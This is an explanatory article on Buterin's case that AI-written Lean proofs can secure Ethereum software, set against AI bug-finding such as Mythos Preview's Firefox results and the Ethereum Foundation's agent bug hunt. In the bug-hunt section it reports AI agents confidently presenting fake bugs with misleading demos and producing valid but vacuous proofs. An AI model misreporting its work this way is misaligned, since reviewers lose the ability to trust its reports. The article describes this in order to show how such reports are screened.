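# Vitalik Buterin's case that AI-verified software will transform crypto security

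## What Buterin argued, and what a machine-checked proof is

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program has stated properties. Researchers have used it for decades on a small number of critical programs, and most software engineers have never tried it. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement. It also runs programs that hold money. An error in one of them can let a thief take the money permanently, so Ethereum's developers have an unusually strong reason to want proofs.

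On 18 May 2026 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, published *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He argued that AI systems can now write both a program and a machine-checked proof about it, and that this could leave defenders in a better position than before AI (Buterin, 2026). He announced the essay on X as a reply to people who think AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible, and wrote, "I have a much more optimistic take" (quoted in EtherWorld, *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*).

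Buterin named four kinds of software as especially good candidates, all of which Ethereum will need for its next major redesign:

- quantum-resistant signatures, which authorise transactions and should withstand an attacker who owns a large quantum computer;
- STARKs, cryptographic proofs that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, which rely on hash functions (functions that reduce any data to a short fingerprint);
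- consensus algorithms, by which Ethereum's computers settle on one history of transactions even when some of them are faulty or dishonest;
- zkEVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that Ethereum itself processed its transactions correctly.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, with Buterin's own reservations in their place, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Bugs cost more on a blockchain than elsewhere. Victims usually have no way to reverse a theft. Where cryptography hides the details of transactions, they may never learn what went wrong, or when.
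2. AI systems are getting better at finding bugs, and attackers can use them. Some people conclude that developers should abandon programs that hold money, or stop publishing their source code.
3. A program is a mathematical object. A claim about what it does is therefore a theorem, and a computer can check a proof of that theorem.
4. Few people wrote such proofs, because the work was obscure and slow. AI systems can now do it, and they need little supervision, since the checker rejects any proof that fails.
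5. Users then have to read only the statement that the proof establishes, and can leave the program itself unread. They gain most where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it.
6. Verification is no cure-all. Developers can prove the wrong statement, or leave a dangerous part of the system unproved. No proof can compare a program with what people actually wanted from it, because nobody can write human intentions down in full.
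7. AI-assisted verification also continues an older trend. Software had been growing safer for decades through better testing, languages that rule out whole classes of memory error, and sandboxes that limit what a faulty program can reach. AI speeds that trend up.
8. The threat from AI bug-finding therefore belongs to a period of transition. Careless code will multiply, but developers can confine it to the edges of a system and keep a small, heavily verified "secure core" in charge of whatever matters most.

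The argument depends mostly on step 5. If the statement that people must read is as long and complicated as the program, they can miss mistakes in the statement just as they would in the program. The case is therefore stronger for some of the four favoured candidates than for others. It is strong for STARKs because the software is very complicated but its main security property fits in a sentence: if a STARK proof that program P turned input x into output y passes verification, then either P really does so or somebody has broken the hash function. Buterin conceded that the other candidates are harder to specify. Nobody has a one-sentence description of everything Ethereum's execution rules should do, so the plan there is to prove that a fast version is equivalent to a slower one that people can read. The desired properties of consensus algorithms are also hard to write down in full.

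### Program, specification, proof and checker

Software can only be correct relative to a list of what it should do, as *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) points out. Formal verification means writing that list and using logic to show that the program does what is on it. It has four ingredients.

The program is the code that runs, and the specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. Common Prefix's *Blockchains and Formal Verification* gives examples, such as that a certain function never costs more than a certain fee, or that calling another function makes Bob richer by a fixed amount. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains two broad types of specification. A safety property rules out something bad, such as a person sending more tokens than they own. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens,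 such as users being able to withdraw their deposits. A program can have one without the other. For example, a contract that blocks every transfer stops people from sending tokens they don't own, but it also stops users from withdrawing their deposits.

The proof is a chain of logical steps from the definition of the program to the specification. The checker is a separate program that accepts the proof only if every step follows. Buterin's essay relies on Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people can write the program, the specification and the proof side by side. Leo de Moura created Lean. He is now a distinguished scientist at Amazon's cloud business and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Older tools of the same kind include Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until recently.

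In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every proof the same way, whether it was written by a professor or by a language model prone to inventing things, so nobody has to trust the author. People still have to trust the kernel, which is why its small size matters so much to the argument about AI, and they have to read the specification.

### Every third Fibonacci number is even

Buterin's worked example is a pattern in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34... Every third number is even and the rest are odd. The sequence never ends, so nobody can confirm this by checking every number. One can instead prove it by mathematical induction, showing that the pattern holds at the start and that wherever it holds, it must also hold one step further along.

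Here it is convenient to advance three numbers at a time. Write F(n) for the nth Fibonacci number. The claim is that for every whole number k, starting from 0, F(3k+1) is odd, F(3k+2) is odd and F(3k+3) is even. For k = 0 the three numbers are 1, 1 and 2, so the claim is true there. Now suppose it is true for some particular k. The next three numbers are:

- F(3k+4) = F(3k+3) + F(3k+2), which is even plus odd, hence odd;
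- F(3k+5) = F(3k+4) + F(3k+3), which is odd plus even, hence odd;
- F(3k+6) = F(3k+5) + F(3k+4), which is odd plus odd, hence even.

Each new block repeats the pattern of the one before it. The first block has the pattern, so every later block has it too.

The Lean version follows the same argument in less familiar notation. It first defines a function, `fib`, by the usual rule. The theorem then expresses odd and even as remainders after division by 2, so the first part of the claim becomes `fib (3 * k + 1) % 2 = 1`. The theorem includes all three parts because each new number depends on the two before it, so this argument could not prove any part on its own.

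The proof starts with the command `induction k`, which splits the work into the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. For k = 0, the command `decide` makes Lean calculate the three remainders and compare them with the claim. If the theorem had stated that F(3k+2) is even, the proof would have failed here, since F(2) is 1. The step from k to k + 1 leaves three goals, one for each new number, and each goal takes two commands. The first, `show`, restates the goal with the new number written as a sum of earlier ones, which Lean permits because the definition of `fib` makes the two forms identical. The second, `omega`, calls a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which works out the remainder of the sum from the remainders already established for the previous block.

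A procedure such as `omega` must also produce steps that the kernel can check, so a bug in `omega` would not by itself let a false theorem through. But the kernel cannot check whether `fib` is the sequence the author intended. If a mistake in the definition had produced a different sequence with the same pattern of odd and even numbers, the theorem would still have been true and Lean would have accepted it, even though it described the wrong sequence.

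The example also helps show why people find this work unpleasant. In some places Lean is more powerful than a human reader, and one word is enough to handle an enormous algebraic expression. In others, the author has to cite the exact law that justifies a trivial step, by a name like `Prod.mk.inj`. Buterin said this mixture is why machine-checkable proofs, which have existed for nearly 60 years, remained a niche pursuit.

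### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A programmer who wanted to test the Fibonacci claim would compute the first million numbers and look for an exception. Finding none would be good evidence for the claim, but it wouldn't rule out an exception among later numbers.

The gap hardly matters for Fibonacci numbers, but it matters for money because an attacker can choose the input. Ethereum's arithmetic uses numbers of 256 binary digits, so a function that adds two of them has 2^512 possible pairs of inputs, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these. *Formal verification of smart contracts* includes a short function that adds x and y to get z, then halts the transaction unless z is at least as large as both x and y. This check guards against overflow, in which a sum that passes the 256-digit maximum starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. Without it, two huge balances could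 add up to almost nothing.

A short argument shows that the function never returns such a result. If the sum overflows, then z = x + y − 2^256. Since y is smaller than 2^256, z must be smaller than x. The check that z is at least x then fails, and the transaction halts. This argument covers every pair of inputs and is shorter than a decent list of test cases.

Tests have one advantage over proofs: they run the real program on a real machine, including any part that a proof has left out or assumed to work. Buterin did not present proofs as a replacement for tests. He described tests, type systems (rules that stop a program from mixing up kinds of data) and formal proofs as parts of one method, in which a programmer states the same intention in several ways and a computer checks that the statements agree. For example, a programmer writing a Fibonacci function in an ordinary language can state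 the intention once in the formula, partly again by requiring inputs and outputs to be whole numbers, and a third time in a list of expected answers.

Verification lets programmers add more descriptions of what a program should do and prove that the program agrees with them for all inputs. They might ask ten friends to list properties the program ought to have, then try to prove each one. When a proof fails, either the program or the property is wrong, and a person has to work out which. This is a more modest claim than "provably correct" suggests, and it is easier to defend. Verification makes errors less likely because the same mistake would have to appear in several independent descriptions to go unnoticed.

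The Ethereum guide also describes model checking, which doesn't need a person to write proofs. A program automatically explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. This works poorly when there are too many states. Theorem proving, the approach in Buterin's essay, can handle infinitely many states, but it has been expensive because it needed a skilled person to guide the prover, which AI systems now do.

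### Why proofs stayed rare

The standard example of how much work such a proof can take is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, unrelated to Lean's kernel). As of 2009, according to Martin Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Kleppmann makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

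Bugs had a lower expected cost than proving their absence, so most organisations did better to live with them. Users also bore much of that cost, which gave developers even less reason to pay for proofs. Even makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom used these methods. The effort deterred individual specialists too. Yoichi Hirai, a verification engineer whose work prompted much of Buterin's essay, explains in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* that roughly ten years ago he read a 2013 research paper that suggested using a proof assistant to write verified machine-level code. He wanted to try the method but never did, because writing the proofs by hand looked too time-consuming. That changed in 2025, when AI began to write them.

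### Smart contracts, the EVM and zero-knowledge proofs

Ethereum was always a likely exception to the economics of cheap bugs because of smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules, without a bank or administrator approving each transfer. Anyone can send it instructions, and its developers typically cannot change it after deployment. If the code contains a mistake, an attacker who finds it can take the assets by using the contract exactly as written. Buterin (2016) compiled an early list of such mistakes in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*. Some were as simple as a mixed-up variable name or a secret stored in public view. Another type was re-entrancy, in which one contract calls a second, which calls back into the first before the first has finished running. Re-entrancy was the flaw in the DAO, an investment fund built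 as a smart contract.

The Ethereum Virtual Machine, or EVM, defines how these contracts run. It is an imaginary computer with a fixed set of simple instructions, and every real computer that processes Ethereum transactions has to imitate it exactly. For example, the addition instruction takes two 256-digit binary numbers off a stack and puts their sum back. The user pays a fee, called gas, for each step, and a program that runs out of gas stops, so no contract can loop forever. The EVM appeals to verification engineers because its rules are short by the standards of programming languages. Mistakes in software that implements the EVM are also more dangerous than mistakes in a single contract, because they could endanger the money in every contract.

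A zero-knowledge proof is a short cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it can hide the data behind the statement. For example, someone can show that a payment follows the rules without revealing who paid whom. Related systems called zkVMs prove that a program produced a certain output from a certain input, so other computers can check the result without rerunning the program. Most zkVMs run programs written in RISC-V, a simple, open instruction set for processors. A zkEVM does the same for Ethereum's own execution.

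Ethereum's developers want both cryptographic and formal proofs because the two cover different things. A cryptographic proof shows that a program turned a particular input into a particular output in one run, while a formal proof in Lean concerns the program itself and covers every run. If the program has a bug, a zkVM will produce a valid cryptographic proof of the wrong answer. Hirai writes in a post for zkSecurity that an investigator would then have to work from the cryptographic commitments in the public record, which look like meaningless numbers, and that tracing the error from them could take a very long time or be impossible. Engineers can often find a bug in ordinary software by studying the damage, but here they need to know beforehand that the program has none.

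### From 2016 to the essay

Ethereum's interest in verification goes back almost to its beginnings. On 1 September 2016, less than three months after Buterin's list of contract bugs, Christian Reitwiessner (2016) announced in *Dev Update* that Hirai was joining the project as a formal verification engineer. Hirai's reasons for taking the job are still a good test of where verification is worthwhile. The target should follow short, simple rules, as the EVM does, carry a lot of value, and be tricky to get right. The community around it should also know that getting it right is important, though Hirai qualified this last condition with "maybe".

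Hirai acknowledged that contract developers would have to do a lot of work, writing their expectations in a machine-readable language and then supplying hints about why the code met them. Typically, they would have to add more and more hints until they noticed a bug, often in the specification. Hirai thought the effort worthwhile for a contract meant to hold many millions of dollars, but an automatic analyser that many people would run seemed better for everything else.

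Progress over the next eight years was modest. On 19 February 2024 Buterin wrote on X that "Ethereum's biggest technical risk probably is bugs in code", and said he was excited about AI-assisted verification and bug-finding as a remedy, as reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin eyes AI to help tackle Ethereum’s 'biggest technical risk'* (2024). That November, Pearce, Konnov and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*, used his remark as the starting point for a panel at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. According to the panel's announcement, verification was not yet widely adopted.

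In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification a mainstream part of software engineering. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and although a specialist still had to guide them, Kleppmann found it easy to imagine full automation within a few years. People also cannot carefully review all the code that AI systems produce, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have humans read it. Fabricated output does little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to shift to writing the specification, which still takes expertise but is far quicker than writing a proof, and expected engineering culture to become a bigger obstacle than technology.

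Buterin made a bolder forecast in the same month, when Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, decided to change its rules to recover $9.4 million that a hacker had stolen. According to a news story that Binance republished, he said that the old belief that bugs are inevitable would stop being true in the 2030s. His claim in the May 2026 essay is narrower. He predicts an end to inevitable bugs only for the secure cores, and he expects the total number of bugs in the world to rise.

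By then the supply side of Kleppmann's prediction was already coming true. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, a talk for the Ethereum conference EthCC on 2 April, Hirai (2026) described verification as cheaper than ever because AI agents were writing the proofs. The talk was about the remaining question of how anyone can know that the definitions inside a proof assistant match the real system. Hirai advised starting with programming languages that can be described in a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare the definitions with what they already know.

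## Why AI bug-finding threatens crypto, and whether attackers or defenders gain

Smart contract developers may be unable to fix a bug even when they know exactly what it is, whereas a browser maker can send users a fix, often before anyone is harmed. If a contract can't be fixed, the best its developers can do is move the money out before someone steals it.

In a zero-knowledge system, a theft may go unnoticed. A thief who finds a flaw in the proof system can make a proof that passes verification for a transaction that broke the rules, such as one that creates money from nothing, and the transaction looks like any other in the public record. Buterin considers not knowing when such a theft happened even worse than not knowing how. Without a date, nobody can tell legitimate balances from those that came from the forgery.

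### What the models could do by spring 2026

Buterin's essay came out six weeks after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by CSIS, an American think tank. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reached a similar view of the model's strength in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to organisations that maintain important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

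Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of those organisations. An earlier Claude model had already led it to fix 22 security-sensitive bugs in one release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview then found 271 more, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. A year earlier, a single such bug in such a well-defended program would have been treated as an emergency.

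Mozilla gave details two weeks later in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting bugs from all sources, it fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. One bug had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third occurred when a web page had a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit counter. Mozilla's fuzzers, programs that feed software semi-random input, had missed it for years.

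Any one of these 271 bugs would not necessarily let an attacker take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out of it. Mozilla also grades severity by symptoms, such as certain memory errors, and generally doesn't check whether a real attack is possible.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from building an exploit that uses it. It found a real jump in building exploits. Across about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

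The evidence that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same bugs on the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one more low-severity flaw, along with four false alarms. Epoch AI judged that the new model improved on older ones by raising fewer false alarms overall and by better ranking real flaws by importance.

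One benchmark in the review concerns Ethereum directly. It consists of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model receives each contract's code and must find a flaw and use it to steal simulated money. Mythos Preview succeeded on every one. Because thieves had already found a flaw in each contract, the perfect score doesn't show how many unknown flaws the model would find in contracts that still hold money. It does mean that anyone with access to a strong enough model can now use skills that once belonged to a few specialist thieves.

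### Three pessimistic conclusions

Buterin quotes several people who have drawn gloomy lessons from AI bug-finding, including that security has become a spending contest. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and on this view a system is safe only if its defenders spend more tokens looking for flaws than its attackers do. That would be especially bad for crypto, because attackers can justify a large budget to rob a contract holding $100 million, while the team that wrote it may be small and earn little from it. Defenders do have some advantage, though, because those who rely on the same code can share the cost of searching it, and one fix protects them all. A proof helps defenders more, since no amount of spending will turn up an input that violates a proved property.

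Another view is that engineers can no longer be sure of their software. In companies where AI writes most of the code, people come to trust that it runs, but nobody can say exactly how likely it is to work. An online shop can tolerate mishandling one order in a million because it can refund the customer, but a contract that holds money can't tolerate that error rate. Buterin partly agrees, and thinks software with minor bugs is often better than no software. But he argues that the loss of accuracy isn't permanent, because AI-written proofs can restore accuracy in the parts that matter.

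The remaining proposal is to stop publishing source code, so that attackers' models have less to analyze. This would do little for smart contracts, whose compiled instructions are public anyway because every computer on the Ethereum network must be able to run them. For other software, it would shut out well-meaning bug-hunters as well as attackers, and users would have to take the owner's word that the code is safe.

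Buterin's dislike of secrecy is also political. The cypherpunks, programmers who wanted cryptography to protect individuals from powerful institutions, believed that on the internet it is much easier to build a secure system than to break one. If they were wrong, he argues, security can come only from very large organisations and from hunting down potential attackers worldwide. This explains why he wants defenders to have the advantage, but doesn't show that they have it.

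### Is the danger temporary?

As evidence, Buterin cites Mozilla, which argues that AI can remove an advantage attackers have had. Until recently, automatic tools found some bugs, and only elite human researchers could find the rest, by reading the code and reasoning about it. This helped attackers, who could put months of expensive human effort into finding a single bug, while Mozilla had to find them all and couldn't afford to. If a machine can find every bug a human can, discovery becomes cheap for both sides, and defenders can afford a complete search. That search should end, because Firefox contains a limited number of defects. Mozilla adds that Mythos Preview had found no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which it takes as a sign that stronger models won't uncover wholly new kinds of bug.

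The argument holds only if programmers fix defects faster than they add new ones. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that this could fail. If AI writes more and more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. The number of defects can also be very large, even if it is finite. In a keynote at Devcon on 3 November 2026, Buterin said that AI had overturned the old expectation that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered bugs (Faridi, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*).

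It is also hard to know when all the bugs have been found. By May Mozilla had not found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, and it did not claim to have. The curl result is more encouraging because it suggests that a program can run low on bugs that current models can find. But the next model may find more, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no bugs remain. A proof does rule out the errors it covers. Good design can also rule out a whole kind of attack. Researchers had sometimes escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, so Mozilla locked all such objects by default. Mozilla later saw in its logs that its AI bug-hunters had tried this route many times and failed.

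In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but he added the condition that they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox meets this condition, and the software that runs Ethereum's network more or less does too, although thousands of independent operators have to install each update. A smart contract that nobody can change does not meet it, because it can't be patched. Once such a contract is in use, easier bug-finding mostly helps thieves, so Mozilla's experience is a reason for optimism only about contracts that developers have yet to deploy.

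Firefox also had an advantage that others may lack, because Mozilla could search its code with Mythos Preview before the public could use the model. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Ethereum's core developers are short of money by comparison. Protocol Guild, which funds them, reported in autumn 2026 that its membership had fallen 9.5% to 172, and one of its organisers warned that the shortfall could slow upgrades, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team* (2026).

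Buterin doesn't seem to think the transition will go well by itself. In October 2026 he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to remove some data useful for cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı*, an article on the Turkish news site Haberler, he thinks developers need to review old code and verify new code before powerful AI attacks become common. If they handle the first serious dangers badly, he fears, governments and companies will respond with identity checks, surveillance and closed models. The restriction gave developers little extra time, since in Moonshot's own tests the model completed 81% of security tasks with the safeguards and 90.5% without them.

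### The Ethereum Foundation's own bug hunt

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum network's development, has tried using AI to find bugs in the code the network depends on. Baxevanis (2026), a member of its Protocol Security team, described the work in July in *The triage is the product*. Many agents search the same code in parallel, coordinating through shared files where each records what it is working on, with no central program directing them. Some agents study a piece of the system and write precise guesses about what might break. Others take one guess each and try to make the failure happen. A third group checks the results and removes duplicates.

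The agents found real bugs, and the foundation has disclosed one of them as CVE-2026-34219. It was in gossipsub, the software that many Ethereum computers use to pass messages to their neighbours. When a computer drops a neighbour, it sends a PRUNE message that includes a waiting time before the two may reconnect. The Rust version of gossipsub accepted any waiting time, so an attacker could send one close to the largest number the software could hold. At a later routine check, called a heartbeat, the software did further arithmetic on that number, exceeded the maximum and crashed.

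Any computer that could connect as an ordinary peer could cause the crash without further authentication, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026). If the victim was a validator, one of the computers that vote on Ethereum's history of transactions, it would stay offline until its operator restarted it, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation’s AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug*. The crash would not have let anyone steal money directly. OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists the bug as medium on one version of the standard severity scale and high on another.

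The developers fixed the crash in version 0.49.4. Twelve days before the crash was disclosed, the same database had published OSV's *GHSA-gc42-3jg7-rxr2* (2026), which describes another overflow caused by the same waiting time. The earlier overflow happened when the software stored the number, and the later one when it checked the number again. The two bugs are a small example of the difference between fixing an error and ruling out a kind of error, because a proof that no waiting time can cause an overflow would have had to cover both.

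Baxevanis was surprised that little of the work went into finding bugs and most of it went into telling real ones from convincing fakes. A fuzzer reports a crash and where it happened. An agent also supplies an explanation, a severity rating and often a demonstration that runs, all presented just as confidently when the bug isn't real. Some demonstrations crash only a test version of the program, not the version people use. Others give a function a value that earlier checks would reject if it came from an outsider. Agents asked for formal proofs sometimes produce proofs that are valid but don't establish anything useful.

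The team's main defence is to count a candidate only once someone other than its author can run a self-contained demonstration against the real code. Candidates that pass are then assessed on whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal set-up, and on how the cost to the attacker compares with the damage to the network. A person makes the final decision.

Baxevanis gives no figures for how many candidates survived, saying they would reveal more about the code than about the method. Almost none held up in mature, heavily audited code, which matches what happened with curl. More held up in code that people had studied less, and in formally verified code where the proof covered a model of the program and people had only assumed that the deployed version matched it.

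The agents were also poor at finding bugs that arise when individually valid steps happen in the wrong order. Re-entrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft, is roughly this type. Baxevanis calls such bugs the most expensive kind. To find them, the team has agents suggest sequences of steps, which a conventional testing program then tries.

This bottleneck probably hurts defenders more than attackers. A thief can test attacks on a private copy of a blockchain and stop at the first success. A defender has to judge every plausible report, fix the real flaws without breaking anything else, and decide when to tell the public. The problem seems to have persisted into November. According to The Block, the foundation had doubled its protocol security team by then, and it called AI a "more urgent risk" than quantum computing because models increasingly found flaws in working software faster than people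 could review them. It also mentioned a separate worry, AI's progress on the mathematics behind cryptography.

Formal verification could relieve some of the pressure, though people would still have to judge whether each proof established anything worth knowing.

### The September exchange

On 6 September 2026 Liron Shapira, an investor and commentator on AI risk, gave a 50% chance that the price of Bitcoin would fall by at least half within two years because of AI. He argued that AI would undermine the supposed guarantees of Bitcoin's security or robustness. Buterin replied the next day that he took the opposite side. According to Crowdfund Insider, he was optimistic about security in the long run, saw the transition as the main problem, and expected Bitcoin to cope well with at least those problems that don't require its community to agree on a change. Attacks on the network layer, for example,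 would need only updates to ordinary software. He described the chance of a real break in Bitcoin's hash functions or its mining system as "tiny", and added that about 90% of his wealth already depended on his being right.

Shapira's forecast concerns confidence in Bitcoin, which could collapse after a frightening demonstration even if the core survived, while Buterin was mostly defending the core. His reply also leaves out the harder cases, in which a whole community would have to agree on new rules under pressure. Events up to then fit either view. AI-assisted attacks had hit wallets and services built around Bitcoin, and the security firm Blockaid counted a 240% rise in crypto security incidents in the first half of 2026 compared with the whole of 2025, as iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin minimiza riesgos a enfrentar por Bitcoin* reports. The protocol itself had not been broken. The price won't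 settle the matter cleanly either, because Bitcoin has lost more than half its value several times for reasons unconnected with AI. Buterin's fortune gives him a strong motive to get the question right, but also one to sound reassuring.

Later that month he made the positive case again, writing that cybersecurity is "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together", as quoted in CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He reasoned that if AI can prove results like Navier-Stokes and Fermat's Last Theorem, it can also prove that a program is secure, however complicated. Only days earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Lean had checked the proof, Quanta Magazine reported.

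The comparison is persuasive about the work of proving, since proofs about programs tend to be long and tedious and seldom need ideas as deep as those behind a famous theorem. But mathematicians had agreed on what the Navier-Stokes question was long before anyone answered it, and there is no such agreement on what "secure" means, as Buterin himself noted. A definition has to account for forged messages, leaked keys, servers under an attacker's control and more, and it can run to over a thousand lines and still leave out something important.

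He also went further than in May, when he mainly emphasized keeping the secure core small. Developers used to verify only the parts they considered critical, and a bug anywhere else could still endanger the whole system. He argued that they now can and must verify entire programs, and Ethereum plans to do so over the next few years. According to Haberler's report *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, he said that messaging protocols, sandboxes and cryptographic systems stand to gain much more than user interfaces, for which the definition of security may grow as long as the code.

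## How AI systems write proofs that a computer checks

Buterin tells readers who want to try formal verification that, realistically, they won't write the proofs themselves. They decide what they want proved, give the task to an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs), and come back some hours later. Meanwhile the agent works in a loop:

1. A person writes the theorem, or approves one that an agent has drafted. From then on it should not change.
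2. The agent writes the program and a first attempt at the proof, usually split into smaller theorems called lemmas.
3. Lean checks the file. If a step fails, Lean returns an error that shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available at that point.
4. The agent uses the error to repair the proof. If the failure has exposed a bug in the program, the agent repairs the program as well.
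5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until Lean accepts the file or the agent has used up its budget.

Most of this is trial and error, so results depend heavily on how long an agent can keep trying. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained on this loop. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, the model solved 44 problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, 493 with a million tokens and 587 with four million. It also proved a speed guarantee for AVL trees, a common way of storing sorted data. That proof took 2.7 million tokens, and the model had to condense its working notes 22 times to fit them into its limited memory.

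### What a person still has to read

The kernel checks every step, so if a model makes a mistake in the proof, the kernel rejects it and the model only has to try again. Other AI-written evidence of safety is weaker. If an AI reviewer reports that a program has no bugs, for example, the reliability of that report depends on how good the reviewer is at finding them.

The person who set the task still has to read the theorem, the definition of every term in it, and the list of assumptions behind it. They can skip reading the program only to the extent that the theorem covers what they care about. For example, if an agent proves that a wallet never sends more money than it holds, the wallet could still send the money to the wrong person.

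### A theorem about signatures

Buterin's example of a statement that a person would have to read comes from a variant of SPHINCS, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that relies only on hash functions.

The basic component signs a single digit. In base 4, the signer picks a secret random number and hashes it three times in a row, which gives four values numbered from 0 (the secret) to 3. Value 3 is public. To sign the digit 1, the signer releases value 1, and anyone can check it by hashing it twice more and comparing the result with the public value. Anyone can also compute later values from a released one, but computing earlier values would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do.

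To sign a message, the signer hashes it, writes the result as a list of digits, and uses a separate ladder for each digit. Real signatures need many digits, but suppose there are only three, [1,2,2]. A forger who sees the signature can hash its third value once more to get a valid signature for [1,2,3], which the signer never approved.

A checksum prevents this. It adds up how far each digit is from the top of its ladder:

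- for [1,2,3], the sum is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is [0,3] as two digits in base 4;
- for [1,2,2], the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is [1,0].

The signer also signs the checksum digits, so the full lists are [1,2,3,0,3] and [1,2,2,1,0]. A forger who starts from the second list can still raise the third digit from 2 to 3 and the last from 0 to 3, but can't lower the fourth from 1 to 0. Starting from the first list also fails, because the forger would have to lower the third and fifth digits.

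The theorem generalizes this to all bases and lengths. If two lists of message digits differ, then each full list has at least one digit larger than the other's digit in the same position, so no forger can get from one to the other by raising digits alone. The Lean version requires that the base is greater than zero, the two lists have the same length, every digit is smaller than the base, and the checksum has enough room. With three message digits in base 4, the checksum can be as large as 9, so one digit is too few, but two are enough because they can hold anything up to 15. If the program kept only the last digit of the checksum, the full lists would be [1,2,3,3] and [1,2,2,0], and the forgery would work again.

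The proof is by contradiction. Suppose each digit in one full list, A, is at most the corresponding digit in the other, B. The message digits differ, so at least one of A's is smaller and none is larger. A's message digits therefore fall further below the maximum in total, so A's checksum is larger. But each of A's checksum digits is also at most B's, so A's checksum can't be larger. Buterin prints the lemma behind this last step and asks whether readers can tell what it means. Most can't, but they don't need to because Lean has checked it.

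They do need to understand the theorem, which he considers barely readable. It uses a function called `wotsFullDigits`, which attaches the checksum to the message digits, and they have to confirm that this function matches the scheme people will use. They also have to notice that the theorem compares only two lists at a time, so it doesn't protect a signer who uses the same ladders twice. Someone who holds both signatures above can take the lower value in each position, which gives [1,2,2,0,0], and climb from there to [3,3,3,0,0], the correct full list for the message digits [3,3,3]. The forgery succeeds even though the theorem is true, so some other part of the design has to prevent anyone from reusing a ladder.

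### The models

Buterin found that both Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek 4 Pro could write proofs of this kind. He also used Leanstral, which Mistral had trained specifically for Lean, and judged it slightly worse than DeepSeek 4 Pro but still very effective. Leanstral has 119 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only about 6 billion of them for each token, so it can run on his laptop at about 15 tokens a second. Being able to run a prover at home matters to someone who wants security without relying on a few powerful companies, although at that speed a proof of 2.7 million tokens would take about two days.

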